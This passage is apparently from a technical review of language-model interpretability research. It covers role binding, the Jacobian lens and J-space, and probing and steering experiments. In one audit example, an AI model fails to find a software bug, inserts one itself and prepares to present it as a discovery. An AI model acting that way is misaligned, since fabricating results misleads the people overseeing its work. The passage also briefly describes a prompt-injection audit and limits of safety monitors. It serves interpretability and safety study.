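| Move a phrase such as "near the tall editor" | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause | 95.8% |

The last three rows come from the tense task. Moving a relative clause in that task could also require changing a verb from singular to plural, and the model usually did so. The average success rate across all 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. Most of the edits in the table are above that average, so some of the others must have worked less well.

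Editing only the state at the affected word was almost as effective when the researchers replaced one word with another, but much less effective when they moved a word to a new role. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself, but to spread information about its role over several tokens. A researcher who reads only the state at "clever" could identify the word but miss some of the information about whom it describes.

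A further test on two of the language tasks checked whether these edits only change a word's place in the sequence. Edits that followed the grammar succeeded, while edits that followed only the word order mostly failed. So the model uses grammatical structure in these tasks, even though full stops mainly store word order.

### One equation behind several methods

If states have this form, the form should also explain why other methods for studying them work. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, which McCoy wrote with Zhang Enyan, derives four such methods from the equation. Its main language data consists of 29,645 sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The two researchers fitted the equation to three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and to the final-layer states at the full stop in three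 language models.

The equation implies that analogies hold between sentences. If two sentences differ only in whether the subject is a doctor or a lawyer, subtracting one state from the other cancels the verb, the object and the baseline, leaving W((f_doctor − f_lawyer) ⊗ r_subject). The difference should therefore be the same whatever the doctor or lawyer does and to whom. In ModernBERT, an embedding model, the actual differences for such pairs of sentences had an average cosine of 0.89 with one another and 0.94 with the equation's predictions.

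To find the subject, one approximately reverses W, unbinds the subject role, and compares the result with each occupation's vector. All three steps are linear, so they combine into a single linear probe that needs no training of its own. On Qwen3-8B, probes built this way identified the subject in 99.7% of sentences and the object in 98.3%, compared with 99.9% for trained probes on both. On ModernBERT, the subject probe reached 89.6%, compared with 99.3% for a trained probe.

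The same calculation can supply the encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), with one latent for each word in each role. These latents were more active on sentences that contained their pair than on sentences that didn't in 95% to nearly 100% of comparisons, depending on the model, against 73% to 98% for ordinary TopK SAEs. The comparison favours the constructed SAEs because the researchers specified in advance which pairs their latents should detect.

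The fourth method, activation patching, copies a state from one run of a model into another to test whether the state affects the answer. If the two prompts differ only in the subject, the equation can predict the difference between their states, so the second run is unnecessary. Across layers and positions, the effects of the predicted states correlated with those of the real states at over 0.999 in all three language models.

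The equation accounted for 90% to 94% of the variation in the embedding models' states (R² of 0.90 to 0.94), but only 64% to 74% in the language models'. Only three words change from one sentence to the next in this data, and the equation had enough adjustable numbers to give every word its own vector in every role. The remaining 26% to 36% must therefore come from imperfect fitting or from the effects of particular combinations of words. To the extent that it comes from combinations, additivity is only approximate even in very simple sentences.

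Some of the missing variation may lie along the same directions. The equation treats each pair as either present or absent, while an SAE can also vary the pair's weight. When the weights could vary, the constructed SAEs reached an R² of at least 0.98 on the language models.

The template's subject is always the second word, so the experiment also can't distinguish a role for subjects from a role for second words. The researchers specified the roles by hand, so the method doesn't yet show which roles to look for in ordinary text.

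### Is "cats-as-subject" one more item in the bag?

A defender of the bag-of-concepts assumption can list pairs of words and roles instead of words alone. "Cats chase dogs" becomes cats-as-subject, chase-as-verb and dogs-as-object, and "dogs chase cats" gets a different list. The state is then a sum of ordinary concept directions, one for each pair.

McCoy and colleagues reply that such a list would need too many concepts. With 50,000 words and 100 roles, there are 5 million pairs, whereas a TPR needs only 50,100 vectors and the matrix W. Even the small set of occupation sentences has 159 pairs (77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs), compared with 82 words and three roles.

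The number of role-filler pairs doesn't by itself rule out giving each pair its own direction, because superposition lets a state store far more concepts than it has dimensions. Learning the pairs is the bigger problem. If their directions were unrelated, a model would have to learn each one separately, and knowing the direction for cats-as-subject wouldn't help it learn the direction for cats-as-object.

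Researchers can test this difference by fitting the equation without some of the pairs. For instance, they can leave out every sentence with "scientist" as its subject. The equation then has to predict the missing direction from "scientist" in other roles and from other words in the subject role. If the directions were unrelated, it could at best place the familiar words correctly and the rest at random. With three unfamiliar pairs, a random arrangement is right one time in six.

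McCoy and colleagues found that the equation did much better than this in the full-stop states of all seven language models, for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic, and for all but one of the small-network combinations. They also checked the test on networks they had built by hand. It succeeded on those that combined roles and fillers systematically and failed on the others.

The two-author study got similar results on a smaller scale. For networks that copied or reversed lists of numbers, the equation's output still led to the right answer for 94% of lists with an unfamiliar pair. For sentences, the researchers ran this test only on the embedding models, where the average R² fell from 0.97 to 0.95.

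In all of these tests, the pairs used to test the equation were not used to fit it, but they had appeared in the network's training data. The results therefore show that the directions for familiar pairs have shared parts. They do not show that a network can handle a pair that was absent from its training data. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier networks that were trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject and often made mistakes when it was an object.

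The objection is correct that a tensor product representation (TPR) is still a sum, but it adds up role-filler pairs instead of single concepts. Unlike in a bag of concepts, "cats" has no single direction, and the sum records who does what. A flat list of pairs can describe each state correctly, but it doesn't show how cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are related, just as a list of the seven days of the week doesn't show their circular order.

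A flat list of roles is less practical for longer sentences, which need roles such as "subject of the clause that describes the object". Wattenberg and Viégas show how two matrices could cover any number of nested roles. Each branching point in a sentence's structure gets the vector M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ represent its two branches. Applying this formula repeatedly multiplies the matrices, and since M₁M₂ generally differs from M₂M₁, each place in the structure gets its own transformation. The DISCOVER experiments used fixed lists of roles, so they don't show whether language models build nested roles this way.

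### Several directions for one concept

Binding also affects the directions researchers extract. Suppose a state has the form x + Ay, where x describes the current word and y the previous one. If toxicity has the direction v when it comes from the current word, it has the direction Av when it comes from the previous word. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. In their idealised example, with m concepts that occur independently, an SAE would probably find 2m directions, two for each concept. A list of three items would give three directions per concept.

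A researcher looking through the dictionary would see two latents for toxicity and might not realise that they differ only in role. Tensor products of two sets of concepts could be worse, because m concepts in each set can form m² combinations, many of which might be too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", which could be missing from a dictionary that has both "inspiring" and "architecture".

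There is some evidence for echoes. The unseen-pair results imply that a word's directions in different roles are related in a predictable way. The two slots that Bogdan and Lindsey found in Qwen3-32B are also consistent with echoes, since "brave" had almost unrelated directions for the current and the previous character. Evidence from SAE dictionaries is more ambiguous. Wattenberg and Viégas mention a dictionary with separate latents for prepositions in scientific texts and in discussions of poetry, but feature splitting could produce such latents without any binding. A stronger test would be to look for a single matrix that maps many latents onto their supposed echoes.

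### The best probe and the best steering vector

Wattenberg and Viégas use the toxicity example to explain how the vector that best predicts a behaviour could differ from the one that best controls it. For a numerical example, we can take just the two entries of the state that record toxicity, with v = (1, 0) for the current word and Av = (0, 1) for the previous word.

If a probe is trained on many different tokens, its data would include both kinds of toxicity, and it might learn v + Av, or (1, 1). If a probe is trained only on the last token of each prompt, and that token is always a harmless word such as "the", the first entry is always zero and the probe learns (0, 1). Both probes can be accurate on their own data.

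Suppose later layers predict the next word using a toxicity score equal to three times the first entry plus the second. If the current and previous words are both toxic, the state is (1, 1) and the score is 4. Subtracting the second probe's direction gives (1, 0). That probe's output is now zero, but the score has fallen only to 3. Among changes of length 1, subtracting (0.95, 0.32) lowers the score most, by 3.16. Subtracting the first probe's direction, scaled to length 1, lowers it by 2.83, and subtracting the second's lowers it by 1.

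The weights of 3 and 1 are invented, but the problem arises whenever later layers use the two directions differently. Looking up "toxicity" in an SAE dictionary would not solve it, because the dictionary doesn't contain those weights. A researcher would have to steer with different combinations of the two latents and measure the output.

Several research teams have reported gaps between prediction and control, but their reports don't show that echoes were the cause. Wattenberg and Viégas call their analysis speculative and note that a probe can also pick up correlations that have no effect on the output. Overlap between directions could also cause a gap, because it can make the correct vector for reading a concept differ from the one for adding it. The closest support for echoes as the cause comes from Qwen3-32B, where a probe could read an answer from both slots although the model used only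 one. A direction from the unused slot would predict that answer without controlling it.

Echoes also make it risky to collect examples of a concept in only one role. If "doctor" is always the subject in the example sentences, and the comparison sentences have other subjects, the difference of means gives a direction for doctor-as-subject. That direction may miss doctors who are objects, and adding it to a state may change who acts instead of making the text more medical. Testing the direction on sentences with the roles reversed would show whether it misses doctors who are objects, but only a steering experiment would show whether adding it changes who acts.

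## The Jacobian lens and its list of active words

SAE latents come without names, and the role-filler equation needs roles that researchers specify by hand. The Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026, avoids both problems by using the model's own vocabulary as the dictionary. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues give every token a direction and describe a state by ranking the tokens. They look for "verbalizable" information, which *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) explains as what a model doesn't say but could if asked.

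### One direction per token

Gurnee and colleagues build the lens for a layer in three steps and then use it in a fourth:

1. They calculate how a small change to each entry of a state would change the final-layer states at the same token and at later ones. The table of these effects is called the Jacobian.
2. They average the Jacobians over token positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each.
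3. They multiply the unembedding matrix by the averaged Jacobian. Each row of the result is the direction for one token, and its entries give the average effect of each entry of the state on that token's score.
4. To read a state, they in effect take its dot product with every token's direction and sort the tokens by the result.

Suppose a state has two entries, and raising the first by 1 raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one passage and by 1 in another. Raising the second by 1 raises the score by 2 in the first passage and lowers it by 2 in the second. The average effects are 2 and 0, so the direction for "spider" is (2, 0). The second entry affects the score in both passages, but it has no influence on the reading because its effects cancel in the average.

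Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many prompts to isolate the model's general tendency to say a word. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes that tendency with the prompt's particular use of the concept. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out, a token's direction is also the one in which a small step raises the token's score fastest on average. The calculation doesn't guarantee the effect of large steps, so researchers have to test those by experiment.

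An older method, the logit lens, skips the averaged Jacobian and multiplies the intermediate state directly by the unembedding matrix. The two lenses give similar results near the output, but the J-lens shows recognisable concepts in earlier layers, even when built from as few as 10 passages. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the J-lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers and mostly lists the next token in the last few. The results below come mainly from the layers in between.

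### J-space is not a subspace

Gurnee and colleagues also approximate a state as a weighted sum of the directions for a short list of tokens, with all weights positive. J-space is the set of all vectors that exactly equal such a sum for at most k tokens, where k is usually 25 or less.

J-space is made up of cones from the origin, one for each choice of k directions. Despite its name, it isn't a linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin, because it doesn't always contain the sum of two of its vectors or the negative of a vector. With the red, green and blue directions from the earlier example and k = 1, the cones are three rays. Neither red plus green, (0.5, 0.87), nor minus red, (−1, 0), lies on any of these rays.

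A vocabulary has more tokens than a state has dimensions, and the tokens' directions typically span the whole state space. If J-space were the linear subspace they span, it would then include every possible state. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of reviews that Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache also stress that J-space is not a linear subspace.

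No single matrix can therefore extract the J-space part of every state. Gurnee and colleagues search for the nearest point in J-space using an algorithm related to matching pursuit, and treat the remainder as outside J-space. Because the dictionary has more vectors than the state has dimensions, other lists of tokens may fit the state equally well.

### Replacing one word with another

The researchers first tested the lens on verbal report. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered. When they swapped the state's weights on the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, the model answered "Rugby".

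If the weights are 5 for "Soccer" and 1 for "Rugby", swapping them adds 4 times the "Rugby" direction and subtracts 4 times the "Soccer" direction. Anything the two directions have in common stays the same.

Lens directions are chosen for their effect on words, so swapping them can be expected to change words. The researchers therefore also tested concept vectors they had found without the lens. To get each vector, they recorded the model's state just before it responded to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, then subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a sum of 16 token directions and a remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part.

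The researchers ran a similar test on questions with an unspoken intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify the animal. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations changed the answer from 8 to 6. For each intermediate concept in 90 such questions, they computed a difference of means using prompts that implied the concept through different clues. They then split each difference into 25 token directions and a remainder.

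| | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the concept's vector in J-space | 6–7% (median) | About 10–15% |
| Success when swapping J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Success when swapping the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space weights held fixed | No effect | 6% |

For naming, a swap counted as successful if the new item became one of the model's five most likely outputs. For two-step questions, the new answer had to become the single most likely output. The last row shows that most of the remainder's effect passed through J-space in later layers.

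The 6–7% figure is a share of the variance of concept vectors, which for a single vector is its squared length. It is not the share of the model's concepts that are in J-space, or a share of the whole state. The J-space share of whole states never exceeded 10% after the researchers subtracted what random directions would explain.

If J-space accounts for 6.5% of a vector's squared length, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part. The researchers rescaled the two parts to the same length before the naming test, so the 59% and 5% don't show how each part would perform at its original length.

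### Where the swaps fail

In a separate set of 50 two-step questions, swapping the J-lens directions of the intermediates succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model apparently used the animal to work out the answer. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

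Swapping the same pair of words in different questions gives the most direct support for treating words as reusable parts. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. If one direction works in all these questions, a researcher doesn't need a separate one for "France in a question about capitals".

Swaps worked less reliably across a wider range of concepts. The researchers tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps for each. Only 76 of the 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when they doubled the strength. Countries worked best and number words worst, and most failures occurred when the original word had a weak reading before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match their tokens.

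These tests also do little to test the bag-of-concepts assumption. The spider question involves one animal and the France questions involve one country, so the model never has to keep track of which of two animals has eight legs. Even a 100% success rate would not show whether J-space records such a pairing.

### Removing the words

Gurnee and colleagues also removed many words at once. They found the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, across a range of layers, and set the state's component along each to zero. They did not remove the directions for the model's ten most likely output tokens, so that the test would target the model's reasoning rather than just block the answer.

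When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Sonnet 4.5 also did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translation, summarising and writing sonnets. But it classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. The damage was much smaller on a set of school mathematics problems when the model could write out its reasoning, probably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

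So some tasks depend heavily on the contents of the list. But removing ten words together can't show whether each acts independently, because it also removes any interactions between them.

Another experiment shows that a word can be on the list without affecting how the model does the task. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its states. The swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but the model still wrote in Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks.

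The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet hardly any numbers appeared in the lens unless the researchers asked a question that required the count. A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

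### Twenty-five words, far fewer ideas

In the middle layers, a typical state has about 25 active token directions. The researchers counted them by adding directions to the sum one at a time, stopping when the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would.

The top 25 words do not necessarily stand for 25 separate ideas. In one test, the model read lists of 80 words, and the measure was how many of them ranked in the top 25 at any of the middle layers. When the model had read only "shark", its states already gave high readings for "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When all the words came from one category, nearly the whole list reached the top 25 within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were in the top 25 at a time, and only one or two at any single layer.

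A high reading for "whale" may therefore indicate only that the topic is sea animals. Some of this may come from the ranking itself, because tokens with overlapping directions rise together. Building a sum of directions instead gives a less repetitive list.

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the 25 words may be facets of a single object or scene, and that a state may be better described as one overall context than as dozens of independent contents. In another of the invited reviews, Butlin and colleagues note that the count could also be too low, because some of the model's active concepts may have no corresponding token. Both objections concern the difference between a token and a concept. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" can be three vocabulary entries even if the model has one concept for all of them.

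### "Spider", "legs" and "eight"

Gurnee and colleagues' example of a bag is a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight", which could mean either that one spider has eight legs or that eight spiders have legs. They think it's plausible that the model arranges the contents of J-space into relations and roles that the lens can't detect. Dawlah and colleagues have since tested this directly.

The study's safety examples show why the missing relations matter. In one audit, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, and the lens listed "fake", "fraud", "prompt" and "injection". In another, Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug, inserted one itself and prepared to present it as a discovery, and the lens again listed "fake". The word referred to someone else's deception in the first case and to the model's own in the second. The researchers could tell the difference because they had the transcripts,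 which supplied information that the word "fake" alone did not.

The first audit also shows a different limitation. The vocabulary has no single token for "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, so the lens lists "prompt" and "injection" separately. A reader has to recognise that they belong together.

A larger dictionary could fix this second problem. Gurnee and colleagues have tried deriving directions for words and phrases of several tokens. With an entry for "prompt injection", the list could include the attack, but it still would not show who attacked whom. This binding problem remains even when every concept has a one-word name, as "spider", "legs" and "eight" do.

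Butlin and colleagues raise a possibility that connects the two limitations. The model might have separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on, much like cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. Either representation could make the model more likely to say "dog". The vocabulary has no separate tokens for the two roles, so both would add to the same entry in the lens, and the list would lose a distinction that the state contained.

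### What the average combines

Two mathematical analyses examine what makes up a token's direction. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) break the averaged Jacobian into response modes. Each mode pairs one direction in the current state with one direction in the final state, and its strength determines how much the first affects the second. Every token's direction is a mixture of the same modes, each weighted by its strength times its alignment with the token's row in the unembedding matrix.

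Suppose there are two modes, and the first responds to (1, 0) with strength 3 and the second to (0, 1) with strength 1. If "spider" has alignments of 0.8 and 0.6 with them, its direction is (2.4, 0.6). If "ant" has alignments of 0.8 and −0.6, its direction is (2.4, −0.6). The cosine between the two directions is 0.88, although the cosine between the words' unembedding vectors is 0.28.

A state of (1, 0) gives both words a score of 2.4, even though it contains nothing that distinguishes a spider from an ant. The first mode might stand for something like "small crawling animal", which need not appear on the list. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes only the second entry of the state, because the two words' directions have the same first entry. A successful swap therefore shows that the model uses the contrast between the two words, but not that either direction is a separate unit.

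Ostrow and colleagues worked out which modes the averaging favours. A mode is strong if a change along it has a large effect on the final states, and if that effect stays similar across later tokens and across contexts. None of these conditions depends on how much of the activations' variance the mode explains, so a J-space can be both influential and small. They tested their predictions on small transformers trained to track a few hidden variables. The lens generally ranked the variables in the predicted order, but nobody knows how well the theory describes a large language model.

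Because the lens favors consistent effects, it could miss a binding index even in states where the model relies on it. A binding index has no fixed effect on any word. For example, swapping the indices of Paris and Rome makes "Rome" more likely in an answer about Alice and less likely in one about Bob. These effects would tend to cancel in an average over many texts, like those of the second entry in the first spider example.

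Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the reading as an expectation over future words. They use the current state to make the best linear prediction of the average of the present and future final-layer states. If the states follow a multi-dimensional bell curve, the slope of this prediction is exactly the averaged Jacobian. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from a bell curve, since a few entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this causes errors. On Qwen3-8B, they found larger errors in earlier layers, where the lens also works worst.

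To the extent that the interpretation holds, two words on a list may be alternatives. If half of the likely continuations mention tea and the other half mention coffee, both words get a moderate score. A text that will discuss both drinks could produce the same list. Someone who reads the list as a bag of concepts would take tea and coffee to be present together in both cases.

There is some evidence that models settle on one alternative early. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences in which one input vector was a mixture of two country names. From about 38% of the way through the network, the states were mostly close to one country or the other. But the ambiguity in that experiment was in the input, which is different from uncertainty about what the model will say next.

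Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the average. Many of these pairs link a token to its own output or to that of a close neighbour, and others involve a few tokens that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. When they rebuilt the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the number of places where a known intermediate concept ranked in the top ten rose from 18.7 to 22.1 per prompt on average. They tested only one model and describe the work as unfinished, but it shows that the words on the list depend partly on which positions the researchers include in the average.

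A word on the list is best treated as a clue to a region of related meanings that the model may be about to express. Treating the word as an independent concept requires more evidence, such as a swap with a close neighbour that changes the answer in the expected way.

### Sentences instead of lists

A natural-language autoencoder converts a state into ordinary text, then tries to rebuild the state from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The text can include phrases such as "prompt injection" and relations such as "the spider has eight legs".

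Gurnee and colleagues regard free-text methods as complementary to the lens. Once they have computed the averaged Jacobian, the lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer and the unembedding step, whereas free-text methods take much more compute. They also warn that free-text descriptions may include confabulated claims, which have no basis in the state.

The autoencoder may have to guess at relations between concepts. A sentence with the verb "deceive" usually needs a subject and an object, so the autoencoder has to choose them even if the state doesn't record who deceives whom. A wrong guess might not make the reconstruction less accurate. If the state held only a bag of concepts, "the model deceives the user" and "the user deceives the model" could both contain everything needed to rebuild it.

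A researcher could check a description by swapping "model" and "user" and reconstructing the state from the altered text. If the reconstruction is just as accurate, the test provides no evidence for the roles in the original sentence. If it is less accurate, the roles carry some information about the state, though the researcher would still have to rule out that reconstruction works better with one word order regardless of the state.

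## A test of whether the Jacobian lens shows who did what to whom

The sentence "the model plans to deceive the user" uses the same words as "the user plans to deceive the model", but a safety team would respond to them very differently. Dawlah and colleagues use this pair to show why it matters whether the Jacobian lens gives only a bag of concepts. A monitor based only on an unordered list of words can't distinguish a deceptive model from one whose user is lying to it.

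The lists for the two sentences might still differ, for example if a word's weight depended on its role. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* left this question open. Dawlah and colleagues tested it with simpler sentences, such as "The doctor treated the lawyer", because these leave no doubt about who did what to whom. They tried to read the roles from J-space with a probe, to change them by steering, and to disrupt them by removing the strongest words.

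### Four versions of each sentence

Each family of sentences has a target noun that appears as both agent (the one who acts) and patient (the one acted on), and in both positions. After each sentence, the researchers add a question such as "Who treated someone?" and the start of an answer, "The", then compare the probabilities of the two nouns as the next word. The table shows a family with "doctor" as the target. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "doctor" to that of "lawyer", so they are positive when "doctor" is more probable.

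| Doctor's role | Sentence | Probability of "doctor" | Probability of "lawyer" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The doctor treated the lawyer. | 0.994 | 0.0002 | 8.75 |
| Agent | The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 0.995 | 0.0002 | 8.37 |
| Patient | The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | 0.267 | 0.726 | −1.00 |
| Patient | The lawyer treated the doctor. | 0.085 | 0.909 | −2.38 |

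The model favours the right noun every time, though much more strongly when the doctor is the agent. Identifying the agent requires both word order and the form of the verb. The doctor is the agent when it comes first in an active sentence or second in a passive one, so the role is an exclusive or of the two.

The main set pairs doctor with nurse, teacher with student, and driver with passenger. It includes active and passive sentences, clefts (such as "It was the doctor who …"), relative clauses, and sentences about giving something to someone. With 50 families for each pair and construction, the test runs each model on 600 families, or 2,400 sentences.

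The three models are Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last is trained to follow instructions. Without editing, they named the right noun in 79.0%, 88.3% and 99.0% of cases. For the main tests, the researchers read and edited each model at one layer, about three-quarters of the way through.

### Reading roles from J-space

The researchers use matching pursuit to split each state into a J-space part, built from up to 16 tokens, and a remainder. As a control, they project every state onto the same 16 random directions. They then train a linear probe on each version of the state to predict whether the target is the agent or the patient. The table gives the probes' accuracies at the last token of the sentence. Guessing would give 0.5.

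| Information given to the probe | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Remainder outside J-space | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| 16 random directions | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space part | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The state contains the information the probe needs, and removing the J-space part barely affects the probe's performance. With the J-space part alone, the probe does slightly worse than with 16 directions chosen at random.

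Part of the loss may come from shortening the list. Matching pursuit keeps the largest components of a state, so it can drop a role signal that is weak but consistent, whereas a random projection keeps some information about all of them. The full lens gives a reading for every token in the vocabulary. If the tokens' directions span the state space, as they typically do, these readings determine the state, and a probe on them could recover whatever a probe on the state can. The result therefore applies to a short list of the kind a person would read, and doesn't rule out a trained detector that uses all the readings.

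The lists contained some grammatical terms. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the top tokens included "sentence", "noun", "Passive" and "pronoun", mixed with meaningless fragments. Someone who knew the word order could use "Passive" to work out who treated whom, but they would need the sentence itself to know the word order.

### Do the probes detect roles in general?

According to the method description, each probe is tested on a pair of nouns left out of its training, but the scores in the table come from probes trained and tested on the same pair. A probe for doctors and nurses could reach 0.98 by learning what distinguishes "the doctor treats the nurse" from "the nurse treats the doctor", without learning anything that applies to drivers and passengers.

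When Dawlah and colleagues left out a pair, accuracy at the last token fell to 0.283 for the whole state and 0.320 for J-space. A probe that had learned nothing would score about 0.5, so these probes tended to give the wrong answer. J-space had the same score in all three models, which suggests that the cause lies in the sentences or labels. The researchers also attribute the reversal to the probing setup, so they treat the scores within pairs as the main result.

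A failure to transfer at the last token wouldn't show that the model lacks general roles either. Suppose the state is a sum of role-filler pairs, as in a tensor product representation. Exchanging the doctor and the nurse then changes the state by

W((f_doctor − f_nurse) ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient))

For the driver and the passenger, the role part of this expression is the same, but the filler part is f_driver − f_passenger. If the two filler differences are perpendicular and W preserves angles, the two changes are perpendicular too. A probe trained on one pair would then fail on the other, even though the model used identical role vectors for both. A better test would train the probe on sentences that contain either "doctor" or "driver" but not both, with each word appearing in both roles, then test it on sentences that contain both words.

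At the target noun, a probe could learn the property "this word is the agent" and apply it to unfamiliar pairs. On such pairs, probes scored between 0.594 and 0.644 using the whole state, compared with 0.510 to 0.524 using J-space. Dawlah and colleagues take this as evidence of a general role direction outside J-space. But in Qwen, probes using a projection onto 16 random directions scored 0.713, well above the 0.594 for the whole state. A projection can't contain more information than the state it comes from, so these scores partly reflect how well each probe avoided learning details of its training pairs. There were only three pairs, so each probe had just two to learn from.

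The scores are also low because some targets come before the words that show their role. In the doctor family, "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" both begin with "The doctor". The state at "doctor" can't depend on later words, so it is the same in both sentences, and no probe can get more than half of these cases right. If the other constructions also show the role of a first-position target only after the target, accuracy at the noun can't exceed 75%. Transfer of 60% is then less weak than it looks. A test limited to targets in second position would show more clearly whether J-space does worse.

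To check robustness, Dawlah and colleagues tried probes that can multiply entries of the state, which reading a tensor product may require, and a wide range of penalties on large probe weights. J-space never did better than the random directions. But the checks of different layers and random seeds in Gemma-3-12B produced accuracies of about 0.32, close to those of the transfer test that fell below chance, so they don't establish that the gap within pairs is equally stable.

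In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) had already found little general role information in the sentence states of four older models with at most 8 billion parameters. They compared "The lawyer saved the author" with "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning, and "The author saved the lawyer", which has the same grammar. The similarity between states followed the grammar, unlike people's similarity ratings. Some attention heads still tracked who did what, whatever the grammar. A model may therefore work out roles by comparing tokens, as it does with binding indices, without storing a simple record of the roles in the state at the full stop.

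### Steering towards "agent"

For the steering test, the researchers mainly use a direction based on gradients. For each example, they calculate which small change to the state would most increase the target noun's score relative to the other noun's when the model answers the question. They average these changes and scale the result to length 1 to get the role direction. They add this direction to the state to push the target towards "agent" and subtract it to push the target towards "patient".

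The push had the intended effect on the answers in Gemma-3-12B. Pushing one way changed the log-odds by 0.94 and pushing the other way changed them by −0.99, while a push in a random direction changed them by −0.01. But a push might make "doctor" a more likely answer without affecting how the model represents who did what to whom. Dawlah and colleagues therefore calculate a binding score, which measures how much the pushes narrow the gap between sentences in which the doctor acts and those in which the doctor is acted on.

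In the doctor family, the average log-odds are 8.56 for agent sentences and −1.69 for patient sentences, a gap of 10.25. If a push towards "agent" adds 2 to the log-odds of the patient sentences and leaves the agent sentences unchanged, because the doctor is already the agent in them, the gap falls to 8.25. If a push towards "patient" subtracts 2 from the log-odds of the agent sentences only, the gap also falls to 8.25. The binding score is the average of these two reductions, which is 2. If each push instead shifts the log-odds of all the sentences by the same amount, the gap stays at 10.25 and the score is 0.

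The actual scores were close to zero and slightly negative. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push moved the answers by 1.26 on average and gave a binding score of −0.18. A push of the same size along the direction for a noun that wasn't in the sentence, such as "chef", gave −0.22. In the other two models, the push also had no more effect than the control. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that J-space contains directions that steer what a model reports about roles, but not the representation it uses to assign them.

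The test can't support that much. The gradient direction is defined as the one that makes the model say "doctor" instead of "nurse", so we should expect it to raise the doctor's score in both kinds of sentence. Even a direction that represented agency would get a binding score of 0 if later layers responded to it linearly, because it would add the same amount to every sentence. The score detects a role direction only if pushing a noun towards a role it already has makes less difference than pushing it away from that role. The formula also doesn't confine the direction to J-space, because the researchers take the gradient with respect to the whole state.

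A check on the editing method also failed. The researchers swapped the lens components of two nouns, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which should have made the model more likely to name the other noun. The probability changed by at most 0.005 in all three models, a tenth of the minimum they had set in advance. The naming experiment in the original J-lens study made its swaps at every token position, whereas these edits changed one position at one layer. By that depth, attention may already have copied the noun to later tokens. Because the method can't reliably replace the noun, an edit that has no effect gives little evidence about the noun's role.

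### Removing the strongest words

The last test sets the state's components along its ten strongest J-lens directions to zero and checks whether the model can still answer the role question. To separate damage to roles from general damage, the researchers also ask which participant matches a professional cue. For each question, they measure the fraction of the original log-odds margin that the model loses. The deficit is the fraction lost on roles minus the fraction lost on professions. For example, if the margin fell by 30% for roles and by 5% for professions, the deficit would be 0.25. The control removes ten random directions instead.

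| Model and edited token | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Deficit, J-space | Deficit, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, target noun | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, last token | 0.790 | 0.792 | 0.000 | −0.007 |
| Gemma-3-12B, target noun | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B, last token | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
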